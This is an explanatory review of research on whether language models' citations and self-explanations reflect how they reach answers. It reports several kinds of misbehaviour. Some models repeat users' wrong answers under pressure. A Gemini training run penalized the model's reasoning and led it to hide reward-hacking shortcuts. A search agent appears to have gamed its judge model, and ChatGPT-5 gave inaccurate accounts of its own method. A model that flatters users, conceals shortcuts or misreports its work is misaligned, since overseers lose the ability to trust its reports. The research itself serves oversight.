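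The models that lost accuracy failed in different ways. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, Nemotron repeated it in 49 percent of its responses. gpt-oss declined to answer 34 times and repeated the wrong answer 19 times on questions it had answered correctly without this pressure. Declining is less harmful than confirming an error, but the user still doesn't get the answer in the passages.

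Agents that had to find the evidence themselves often did not open it. Pagadala and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents on about 25 questions each, with and without an earlier wrong answer. Even when the researchers placed a page containing the correct answer at the top of the first search results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46 percent of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the conversation worked better, raising accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron compared with supplying a passage that did not settle the question.

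Nemotron's gain was smaller mainly because it often failed to answer, rather than because it misread the passage. In 19 of its 51 runs with the decisive passage, it kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit and then returned no answer, even when asked for one. Of the 26 answers that the scoring program could read, 21 were correct.

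## Did the model use the evidence it cites?

A model can produce a claim from memory and cite a passage that supports it. This is called post-rationalization. Some systems do this by design, writing the answer first and then searching for passages that agree with it. It can also happen when the model is given the passages first and cites them as it writes. Checking whether a passage supports the claim can't detect post-rationalization, so researchers have to change what the model reads and see whether its answer or citations change.

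### Planting words in an uncited passage

Wallat and colleagues devised such a test in 2024. They gave real user questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, to Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite its sources. They then copied a short phrase from the model's answer into a passage it had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't answer the question, so a model that cites only what it used should not cite the altered passage.

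The published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. When the researchers added that name to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited the Nixon passage as well.

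This happened in 12 percent of cases when the altered passage came from an unrelated question. The rate was 57 percent for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for passages it had cited for something else. These figures include only runs in which the model repeated the original phrase.

### What happens without the planted words

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in September 2026 with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, they asked it who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about Ledger that mentions the role. They then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the passage about Ledger was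 still available.

The model might sometimes cite an altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control and subtracted its rate:

effect of planting = P(passage cited | words planted) − P(passage cited | no words planted)

In their main version, they added the words to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. The control rate must be zero because, without the added words, the prompt is identical to the original, and the model always picks its most likely next word, so it repeats its original answer. In a second version, they replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question. The model might cite that passage by itself, so they ran 7,625 controls, and the model cited it in only 17.

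In the third version, Khan and Bhuyan added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. Because they had selected only passages that the answer already cited, the model cited the passage in 100 percent of cases without the planted words. With the words, it cited the passage somewhere in its answer in 79 to 90 percent of cases, which would look like widespread post-rationalization without the control. On one set of questions, planting the words lowered the rate by 16 points, from all 69 cases to 58. When they counted only citations for the sentence they had copied the words from, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

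Wallat and colleagues' 55 percent figure doesn't have this problem, because they also counted only citations for the copied phrase. Their rates may be higher partly because Command R+ could cite the altered passage alongside others for the same phrase, whereas Qwen had to choose exactly one passage per sentence.

### Search agents trained to give correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. During training, a program compared the agents' final answers with reference answers and rewarded correct ones. The table shows the effect of planting in the main version, in percentage points.

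| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

On NQ and HAGRID, about one in seven of the base model's citations moved. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth. That dataset uses general web pages instead of Wikipedia and draws longer answers, but Khan and Bhuyan can't say which difference explains the lower rate.

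None of the agents did detectably better than the base model. R-Search did worse on all four sets, though only the difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. This isn't surprising, since an agent that cited the wrong passage lost no reward.

However, the study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points. On NQ, a seven-point drop would halve the rate, so the study could have missed a smaller but useful improvement. All four models are also small, with about 7 billion parameters. The agents had learned to run their own searches, but the study gave them five fixed passages, and they might cite passages differently when they choose their own. Search-R1 declined to answer 42 percent of the NQ questions, compared with 30 percent for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

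### Was the model just following instructions?

Khan and Bhuyan had told the model to answer using only the passages, and the altered passage did contain planted words from the answer. The model could therefore have cited it because it was following the instruction, rather than post-rationalizing. They acknowledge this objection but did not check by hand how often it applies.

Wallat and colleagues tested something close to it by giving Command R+ only the altered passage it had cited. The model produced the original phrase in 14 to 21 percent of these cases, compared with 30 to 43 percent when it received passages it had originally cited. Most altered passages were therefore not enough to produce the answer. But the originally cited passages often failed too, so the comparison weakens the objection without ruling it out. Obedience also doesn't explain why Qwen chose the cartoon over a passage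 that described Ledger's role.

A more serious problem is that the test doesn't show whether the model used the passage it originally cited. Qwen may have relied on the passage about Ledger the first time and switched only when the one about the cartoon matched its wording more closely. A model can also answer from memory and still cite the best passage, in which case planted words may not change the citation. Khan and Bhuyan measured how often a few matching words can change which passage a model cites, but they read their results as the share of citations that are unfaithful.

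### Changing the fact in every passage

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) uses another test, which avoids the obedience objection. It takes a date or number that appears in both the model's answer and its passages, changes it everywhere in the passages, including the titles, and asks the question again. A model that reports the new value has relied on the passages, while one that repeats the old value has answered from memory, since no passage still contains it.

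Qwen2.5-7B used its sources when altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and it wrongly wrote that Apple had released the phone on June 29, 1967. But when the passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, the model wrote the correct year, 1037, and cited two passages for it.

Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of these claims carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. A citation was therefore no evidence that the model had used a source.

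How often a model answered from memory depended on the size of the change. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 4.6 percent of cases when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and in 16.3 percent when they moved them by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgment, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often the model ignores its evidence. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes repeated the altered date but warned the reader about it. When the passages it was given dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it gave that year and added that the source might contain an error.

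Models usually used the passages even when they could answer without them. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without seeing any passage, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. However, this test puts the model's memory and its sources in conflict. Normally the two agree and either would be enough to produce the answer, so the question of which one the model used may have no single answer.

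Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify which claims came from the model's memory without altering the passages, by measuring how much the passages changed the model's predictions for the disputed value. Fewer than half of the claims this method ranked as most suspicious came from memory, because it mainly detected what the model already knew. Wallat and colleagues suggest that models should cite "model memory" when they answer without a source, but there is no reliable way yet to check such a label.

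Small language models trained to judge whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at detecting when an answer came from memory instead of the passage. Abbas and colleagues conclude that support checks can't detect this problem. That is true in ordinary use, where the passage contains the remembered fact, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate it. The altered passages no longer contained the remembered date, so the checkers failed a support check they should have been able to pass by comparing dates.

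### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other, to see which parts changed its tendency to add a citation.

In one example, the question was "What is the capital of Uganda?" and the document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The decision to cite depended heavily on the match between "Uganda" in the document and in the question. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. van Dort and Heuss suggest that the process that decides whether to cite may run in parallel with the one that produces the answer. But they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so the two processes may overlap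 more than their results show. They also studied only one model, mostly with a single document at a time.

Their explanation fits the planting results. The cartoon summary already mentioned Batman and the Joker, so it matched the question before Khan and Bhuyan added Ledger's name. Citations moved less often to passages from unrelated questions, which usually lack such matches. On HAGRID, the effect was 7.6 points for those passages and 14.8 for passages retrieved for the question itself.

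### Removing evidence from an agent's record

Researchers can run similar tests on an agent's own record. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a method that deletes one of ten search results at a single step, then replays the run from that step with everything earlier unchanged. If the agent then acts differently, the deleted result may have been the reason. But the same agent can behave differently between runs, so researchers need to know how much it varies when nothing is deleted.

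*DataTrace* (2026), which tests agents that look for the causes of data problems, hides key evidence as soon as a tool call reveals it. Hiding it changed the agents' diagnoses only modestly. The agents may not have relied on the evidence, or may have found the same information elsewhere. The experiment had no repeated runs with the evidence left in place, so some of the changes may have been due to chance.

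*From Evidence to Action* found clearer effects. In 43 cases, the researchers withheld one record that was decisive for whether the agent should act. For three agents, this lowered the share of runs in which they acted by 37 to 45 percentage points. The agents did depend on the record, but they still acted in about half of the runs without it. In the cases where the researchers instead changed a record so that it ruled out the action, the share fell by 55 to 70 points.

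In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, the agent called the tool that should have supplied it, though possibly only after acting. If such an agent had received the record, it could have cited the record as the reason for an action it would have taken anyway.

### Rewarding agents for using what they find

Search agents usually write out their reasoning between searches, so one can also check whether the reasoning fits the search results. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge this for several agents. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, Search-R1's reasoning made proper use of the retrieved text 56 percent of the time. Another agent, DeSA-7B, did so only 16 percent of the time but answered almost as many questions correctly (42.4 percent, compared with 43.3 percent for Search-R1).

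In one run, a version of Search-R1 wrote only that it needed to find out who had won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then answered "Wilhelm Röntgen". The answer is correct, but the reasoning doesn't lead to it.

Xu and colleagues then built VERITAS, a training method that rewards search agents for more than the final answer:

R = R_answer + 0.05 R_evidence + 0.02 R_reasoning

The first term rewards a correct answer, the second rewards reasoning that a smaller model judges to use the retrieved text, and the third rewards an answer that appears in the reasoning just before it. The most accurate version left out the third term. Averaged over seven question sets, it raised Search-R1's score for using retrieved text from 60.8 to 69.7 percent and its accuracy from 43.1 to 44.7 percent.

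When the researchers included the evidence reward from the start of training, the evidence score rose to 76.6 percent but accuracy reached only 43.3 percent. They think the agent learned to satisfy the judge and explored less for better ways to answer, so they introduced the reward only after the first pass through the training data.

The gain in the evidence score may overstate the improvement, because the model that supplied the reward also measured the result. That model had agreed with a human reader on 91 of 100 examples, but the agent may have learned to exploit the model's mistakes. A judge that reads only the reasoning also can't tell whether the agent relied on the evidence, because an agent could summarize a passage accurately and still answer from memory.

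Khan and Bhuyan propose a training penalty that would more directly test whether an agent uses the evidence it cites. During training, a program would plant words from the agent's answer in an uncited passage and lower the reward if the agent switched its citation to that passage. They have not tried this yet. Because they always put the words at the end of a passage, an agent might just learn to ignore stray text there without relying any more on the sources it cites.

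### When it matters whether the model used the source

For someone checking a single claim, it may be enough that the cited passage supports it. A reliable passage that establishes the claim is a good reason to believe it, wherever the model got the claim. If the model answered from memory, the passage may even provide a second source, whereas a claim copied from the passage has only one. But a model that searches for passages that agree with its answer may cite the one that does and ignore four that contradict it, and a reader who opens only the cited passage won't notice.

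Whether the model used the evidence matters more when the citation is supposed to explain a decision. Suppose an airline's AI agent refuses a refund and cites the fare rules. The rules explain the refusal only if the agent would have decided differently under different rules. If it refuses every such request regardless of the rules, the citation may justify the decision without being the reason for it.

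Whether the agent used the cited evidence also matters when people use past answers to predict future ones. Suppose the airline checks fifty replies about baggage fees and finds that the cited page supports every one. If the agent reads the fees from that page, its replies should stay correct when the fees go up. If it learned the fees in training, it may keep quoting the old ones while citing a page that lists the new ones. Checking each new reply against the page could catch the error, but the airline couldn't predict it from the fifty earlier checks. The airline could test for this in advance by changing a fee on a test copy of the page and asking the agent again.

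## Does an explanation report how the answer was reached?

An airline's agent that refuses a refund can also give its reason in words, such as "your fare was non-refundable". Like a cited rule, that reason may justify the refusal without having produced it. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it reports what produced the answer. To tell whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need something to compare it with, but they usually can't observe the real cause directly.

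### Reasons that leave out the cause

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation reports how it reached its answer by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed models a series of solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. In their explanations, they justified A from the content of the question and almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran a similar test on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints to the questions, and models that changed their answer because of a hint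 often didn't mention it in their reasoning.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, another team at Anthropic (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. Its internal activity showed two calculations running in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned that description from its training text.

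Tracing a model's internal activity takes a lot of work, and outsiders can't do it with most commercial models. Testing with planted hints is easier, but it is informative only if the model follows the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that newer models do this less and less, so the test stops finding anything whether or not their explanations have improved. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged having no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

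### Asking what would change the answer

A counterfactual test can check an explanation without using a hint. Suppose a model judges that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have changed its answer, and the model replies that it would have predicted a low risk at a pressure of 110. The clinician can check this by describing the same man with a pressure of 110 in a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answer.

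This example comes from Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, who tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. A model that passes the check at 110 might also have predicted a low risk at 134, in which case its reply was true but gave a poor idea of what mattered. The researchers therefore also measured how far each proposed change went beyond the smallest one that would have worked:

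excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here x is the original case, x′ is the changed case the model proposes, and x* is the case nearest to x for which the model actually gives a different answer. The distance d is scaled so that the greatest distance between any two cases is 1. Finding x* requires knowing the model's answer to every possible case, so the researchers used small prediction tasks with two to four features and fewer than 2,000 cases each. In one, the model predicted whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

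When the models were simply asked for a change that would reverse the answer, they nearly always found one. On a task about predicting income, 97 percent of the changes worked on average, but across all tasks only 2.9 percent were the smallest possible. o3's changes worked every time, but overshot by an average of 16 to 50 percent of the full range, depending on the task. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house available in 46 percent of cases. That house had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Almost anyone would expect it to be expensive, so we learn very little from the answer about how o3 judges houses.

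The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction. The models now changed too little, and the share of changes that worked on the income task fell from 97 to 36 percent. No model found the exact smallest change in more than 32 percent of cases on any task. Changing too little is more harmful than changing too much, because the explanation is then false. A patient might lower his blood pressure to the level the model gave and find that its prediction stayed the same.

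Random variation in the models' answers doesn't seem to cause the failures. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4 percent of its failed changes failed under all 50 wordings. More capable models did no better than the others, and neither did models that reason at length before answering. However, all seven models date from 2024 or 2025.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were better at editing a text to change their own verdict on it. The study tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. Each model judged whether a movie review was positive or negative, or how two sentences were logically related. It then edited the text as little as possible to reverse its verdict,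 and judged the edited version. An edit worked if the verdict changed. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The smallest model that Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, so they would have missed an improvement that happens mostly among smaller models. They also set a harder standard by checking whether a smaller edit would have worked. Kalyvas and colleagues couldn't check this, because no one can list every possible review, but they did measure how much of the original text survived.

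The rise with size may also reflect larger models' skill at writing and judging reviews rather than self-knowledge. If a model changes "dull" to "gripping" throughout a review, almost any competent reader will change their verdict. One could check this by giving each model's edits to other models. If the edits reversed the other models' verdicts as often as the first model's, they would show what makes a review sound positive in general, but not what the first model relied on.

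Kalyvas and colleagues also compared ways of asking for the edit. In one, the model first had to identify the words behind its verdict and then change them. This made the edits smaller and concentrated them on words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but the edits reversed the model's verdict less often. They conclude that such a prompt can make explanations look more convincing without making them more faithful, though they inferred how convincing the explanations looked from the overlap with the annotators' markings and did not ask readers. The most faithful edits usually came from a simpler method, where the model edited the text in the same conversation where it had given its verdict.

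### Letting someone else predict the model

A model that can't find the exact point where its answer changes may still give useful reasons. If an agent says it refused a refund because the fare was non-refundable, a customer with a refundable fare can expect a different answer. Simulatability tests measure how much an explanation helps with predictions like this.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran such a test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model read a description of a patient, predicted whether the patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then received the description, the answer and a second patient who differed from the first in at most two features. It had to predict what the first model would answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The second patients came from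 the same medical dataset, so they were more realistic than cases made by inserting random words. The score is the gain in the predictor's accuracy, divided by the largest gain that was possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right in 80 of 100 cases without the explanations and 86 with them, the normalized gain is 6/20, or 30 percent. This is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected ten wrong predictions and made four right ones wrong.

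The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets and averaged the results of five predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for all 18 models, with normalized gains of 11.0 to 36.5 percent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in accuracy. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the reasoning a model wrote before answering instead of the explanation it gave the user. The gain varied by subject, from 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas to 42.8 percent on diabetes.

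No explanation could have made the predictions perfect, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. The researchers estimated that a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. With the explanations, the gain was about 35 percent for each model, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

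Some explanations made predictions worse. For the ten models with published figures, between 5.8 and 15.1 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The smallest models had the highest rates. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices spare the women, which fits a preference for saving women better than a principle of not intervening. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

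The wider results give little support to the idea that models hide their biases, even though cases like this suggest it. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were misleading more often if the second person differed from the first in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne, Kang and colleagues think models mostly struggle to describe how they weigh the factors that matter to the task.

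### Whose explanation is it?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if its author knows nothing about the model. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalized gain with each kind of explanation, averaged over three models per family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
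|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were more useful in every model family, and the differences were too consistent to be chance. Some of the advantage may come from models rereading the reasoning they wrote before answering. But the Gemma models don't write such reasoning and still had an advantage, so models seem to have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

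But that knowledge accounts for only a small part of the gain, since another model's explanation was 88 to 95 percent as useful as the model's own. The explanations could still be faithful, because models that learned from similar text may weigh a patient's age or cholesterol in similar ways, and then one model's reasons also describe another's. Much of the normalized gain of 36.5 percent could come from a general description of how models tend to judge such cases, so it doesn't mean that a model can report a third of what goes on inside it.

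The tests also used yes-or-no questions about a few listed features, and the models had no obvious reason to misreport how they decided. An agent's explanation of fifty steps of work may be less faithful, particularly if an honest account would reveal that the agent broke a rule.

### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues object to testing language models by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes. Such tests assume that models which give the same answers reason in the same way, that a model treats similar inputs similarly, and that each part of an input contributes separately to the answer. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, or change its answer when someone removes a comma. It may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in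 training. Some models still assign a sentiment to a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses one.

Random variation and wording are real problems, but researchers can measure their effects. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues did so with their 50 rewordings, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues did so by estimating the best score a predictor could reach. The second study also used real cases and let two features change together, which partly addresses the worries about artificial inputs and separate contributions.

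A model that ignores its input is less of a problem for the tests. If its explanation points to certain words and removing them doesn't change its answer, the test has probably found an unfaithful explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this. They leave simulatability out of their discussion because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, so their objections don't directly address the strongest opposing evidence.

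They also argue, more basically, that a model's explanation is unlikely to come from genuine introspection, because the model produces it in the same way as its answer, with no access to information about how it produced that answer. The comparison with other models' explanations is evidence against the strongest form of this claim, but an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points is too small to remove most of the doubt.

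Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers also ask whether explanations are actionable, meaning that they help people make better decisions. For example, a model could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. It would then matter little whether those reasons had produced the model's own opinion. But they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so they still need a way to measure faithfulness. The paper suggests improvements to existing tests but doesn't offer a new one.

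In the position paper *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (May 2026), Wang distinguishes between predicting a person's decision, producing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. A model could do the first two well without identifying why the person decided as they did. The paper is about models that explain people's decisions, but the same distinction applies to models that explain their own answers.

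Suppose a model correctly predicts that somebody will turn down a gamble and attributes this to a strong dislike of losses. Wang would want researchers to change what counts as a loss, for example by describing the same outcomes as smaller gains, and check whether people's choices change as the explanation implies. They should also check that someone who knew only the choice could not have explained it equally well. One test of this second kind replaces a model's explanation with another model's, and self-explanations passed it narrowly.

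Even a wide margin would not show how a model reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the one is misleading about the calculation, but someone who believes it will still correctly predict the model's answer to 36 plus 59, and to most other sums that it gets right. That may be enough for a person who only wants to predict the model's next answer, but not for one who wants to know where its method will fail, because rough estimates may fail on different sums from the schoolbook method.

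People also have trouble explaining themselves. Wang cites a well-known experiment in which researchers secretly switched the outcome of participants' choices, and they gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. Psychologists therefore treat what people report about their own thinking as evidence that needs checking, and Wang argues for treating models' accounts of decisions the same way.

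### Penalizing what a model writes

Training can make a model's account of its own work less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without properly doing the task.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as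 often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the first run.

This matters to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to check for shortcuts. Suppose one solution in five takes a shortcut, and the model never mentions a shortcut it did not take. A solution whose reasoning mentions no shortcut would then have about a 3 percent chance of containing one at the start of training and about an 8 percent chance by the end.

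Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Rewarding good reasoning, as Xu and colleagues did with their search agents, carries a related risk. Both penalties and rewards act directly on the text, so the easiest way for a model to earn more reward may be to change what it writes without changing how it gets its answer.

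## Do better explanations go with correct answers?

Whether an explanation is faithful is separate from whether the answer is correct. A model can faithfully report the bad reason behind a wrong answer, or give an unfaithful explanation for a right one. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where this is easy to see, in which a model decides whether two records describe the same thing.

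One illustration from the paper compares a record for a Nikon D850 with a "Full-frame CMOS" sensor to a record for a Nikon D750 with a "CMOS" sensor. These are different cameras. The right-hand column of the table adds an invented pair. Both of its records are for a D850 but still describe the sensor differently, and the model wrongly decides that they are different cameras.

| | Right answer (D850 and D750) | Wrong answer (D850 and D850) |
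|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation | The model cites the names. If someone makes the names match, its answer changes. | The model cites the sensor descriptions. If someone makes them match, its answer changes. |
| Unfaithful explanation | The model cites the names. If someone makes them match, its answer stays the same, because it had relied on the sensor descriptions. | The model cites the sensor descriptions. If someone makes them match, its answer stays the same, because it had relied on the prices. |

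The two explanations in each column read the same, but a reader who knows cameras could reject both explanations in the right-hand column, because describing a sensor more fully doesn't make it a different sensor. An explanation can therefore expose a wrong answer if it gives a reason the reader can judge.

Faithfulness and correctness might still go together in practice. Hard cases could produce both wrong answers and muddled accounts of them, for example.

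### Are explanations of right answers more faithful?

Teofili and colleagues had three models score each part of a record by how much it had contributed to their decision. They then removed the highest-scoring parts, from the top 10 percent up to the top 90 percent, and measured how well the model still performed. If the explanation is faithful, performance should fall quickly. Their score is the area under the performance curve, so a lower score means a more faithful explanation. They compared right and wrong answers by subtraction:

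gap = score(right answers) − score(wrong answers)

A negative gap therefore means that explanations of right answers were more faithful. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was −0.47 when the researchers asked only for an answer with explanations, and −0.48 when they asked for step-by-step reasoning. It shrank to −0.09 when the prompt included ten worked examples. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was always between −0.05 and 0.

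The Claude result is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify how it measured performance among the wrong answers. If it compared them with the true labels, performance in that group would start at zero. Removing a part that misled the model could then correct the answer and raise the score, which would make a faithful explanation look unfaithful.

The models also proposed changes to the records that were meant to reverse their answers, with mixed results. With the simple prompt, Claude's changes worked 12 percentage points less often when its original answer was right than when it was wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, they worked 13 points more often when the answer was right, and with examples, 11 points more often.

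ChatGPT-5 was usually right without giving a believable account of its method. When the researchers asked how it had calculated its scores, its most common explanation was that it had run a standard algorithm, but several responses described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders".

Teofili and colleagues also generated explanations without relying on the models' own accounts, by repeatedly altering the records and observing how the answers changed. These explanations were more faithful than the models' own, and about equally faithful for right and wrong answers. They are therefore useful for investigating a known error, but their faithfulness can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

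### Do explanations of right answers mention better evidence?

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, looked at the words that explanations mention. DeepSeek-R1 sorted about 100,000 texts into categories and explained each choice. The texts were movie reviews (IMDB), news stories (AG News) and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies (WikiOntology).

To decide which words counted as evidence, Patil trained two simple classifiers, a logistic regression and a support vector machine, on the same kinds of text. Both add up a contribution from each word or word pair, so anyone can see what they rely on:

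contribution of word f = TFIDF(f, x) × β(c, f)

TFIDF measures how prominent the word is in text x, and is larger for words that are frequent there but rare elsewhere. β is the weight the classifier learned for that word and category c. A positive contribution supports the category, and a negative one counts against it. For each text, Patil took up to five of the strongest words for the category and up to five against it, then counted how many appeared in DeepSeek's explanation. The table shows the average percentages with logistic regression.

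| Texts | Supporting words, right answers | Supporting words, wrong answers | Contradicting words, right answers | Contradicting words, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 51.5 | 30.2 | 12.0 | 21.1 |
| AG News | 53.4 | 47.2 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| IMDB | 27.7 | 21.2 | 13.0 | 19.8 |

Explanations of right answers contained more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones on all three sets. With the support vector machine, every difference was larger, and the gap in supporting words for news stories doubled to 13 points. These averages don't give a likelihood ratio, which would require knowing how many right and wrong answers had explanations that scored above some cutoff.

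Part of the pattern may come from how Patil labeled the words. In the paper's detailed description, each word is labeled by whether it supports or contradicts the category that the simple classifier predicted, which may not be the one DeepSeek chose. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a story as technology, while DeepSeek labels it as business and mentions "shares". That word supports DeepSeek's answer, but it would count as contradicting evidence. The difference between right and wrong answers would then partly reflect disagreement between the two models, which can be detected without reading any explanation.

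Patil also reran DeepSeek after removing words from the news stories. Its accuracy was 87.7 percent without the contradicting words and 85.4 percent when Patil removed random words instead. So the contradicting words seem to have misled the model, but this doesn't show that readers can tell from its explanations when it has been misled.

### Does learning to give reasons improve the answers?

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B, a small and now old model, on 18 tasks. For each task, they trained one copy on questions and answers alone and another on questions with a rationale before each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer.

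Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four math datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. When the researchers replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length, accuracy no longer fell, so the drop came from the content of the rationales.

The researchers also tested reliability, meaning whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. They had the model answer each question ten times and used the share of answers that agreed with the most common one as its confidence. They then sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

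ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of questions in group m, and N is the total. If the model is right on 60 percent of the questions where its confidence is 90 percent, that group has an error of 0.3. On 12 of the 18 tasks, the error was lower with rationales than without. On the five tasks that improved most, the average error fell from 0.51 to 0.06. But this confidence came from agreement among ten attempts, so a person reading a single rationale would not have seen it.

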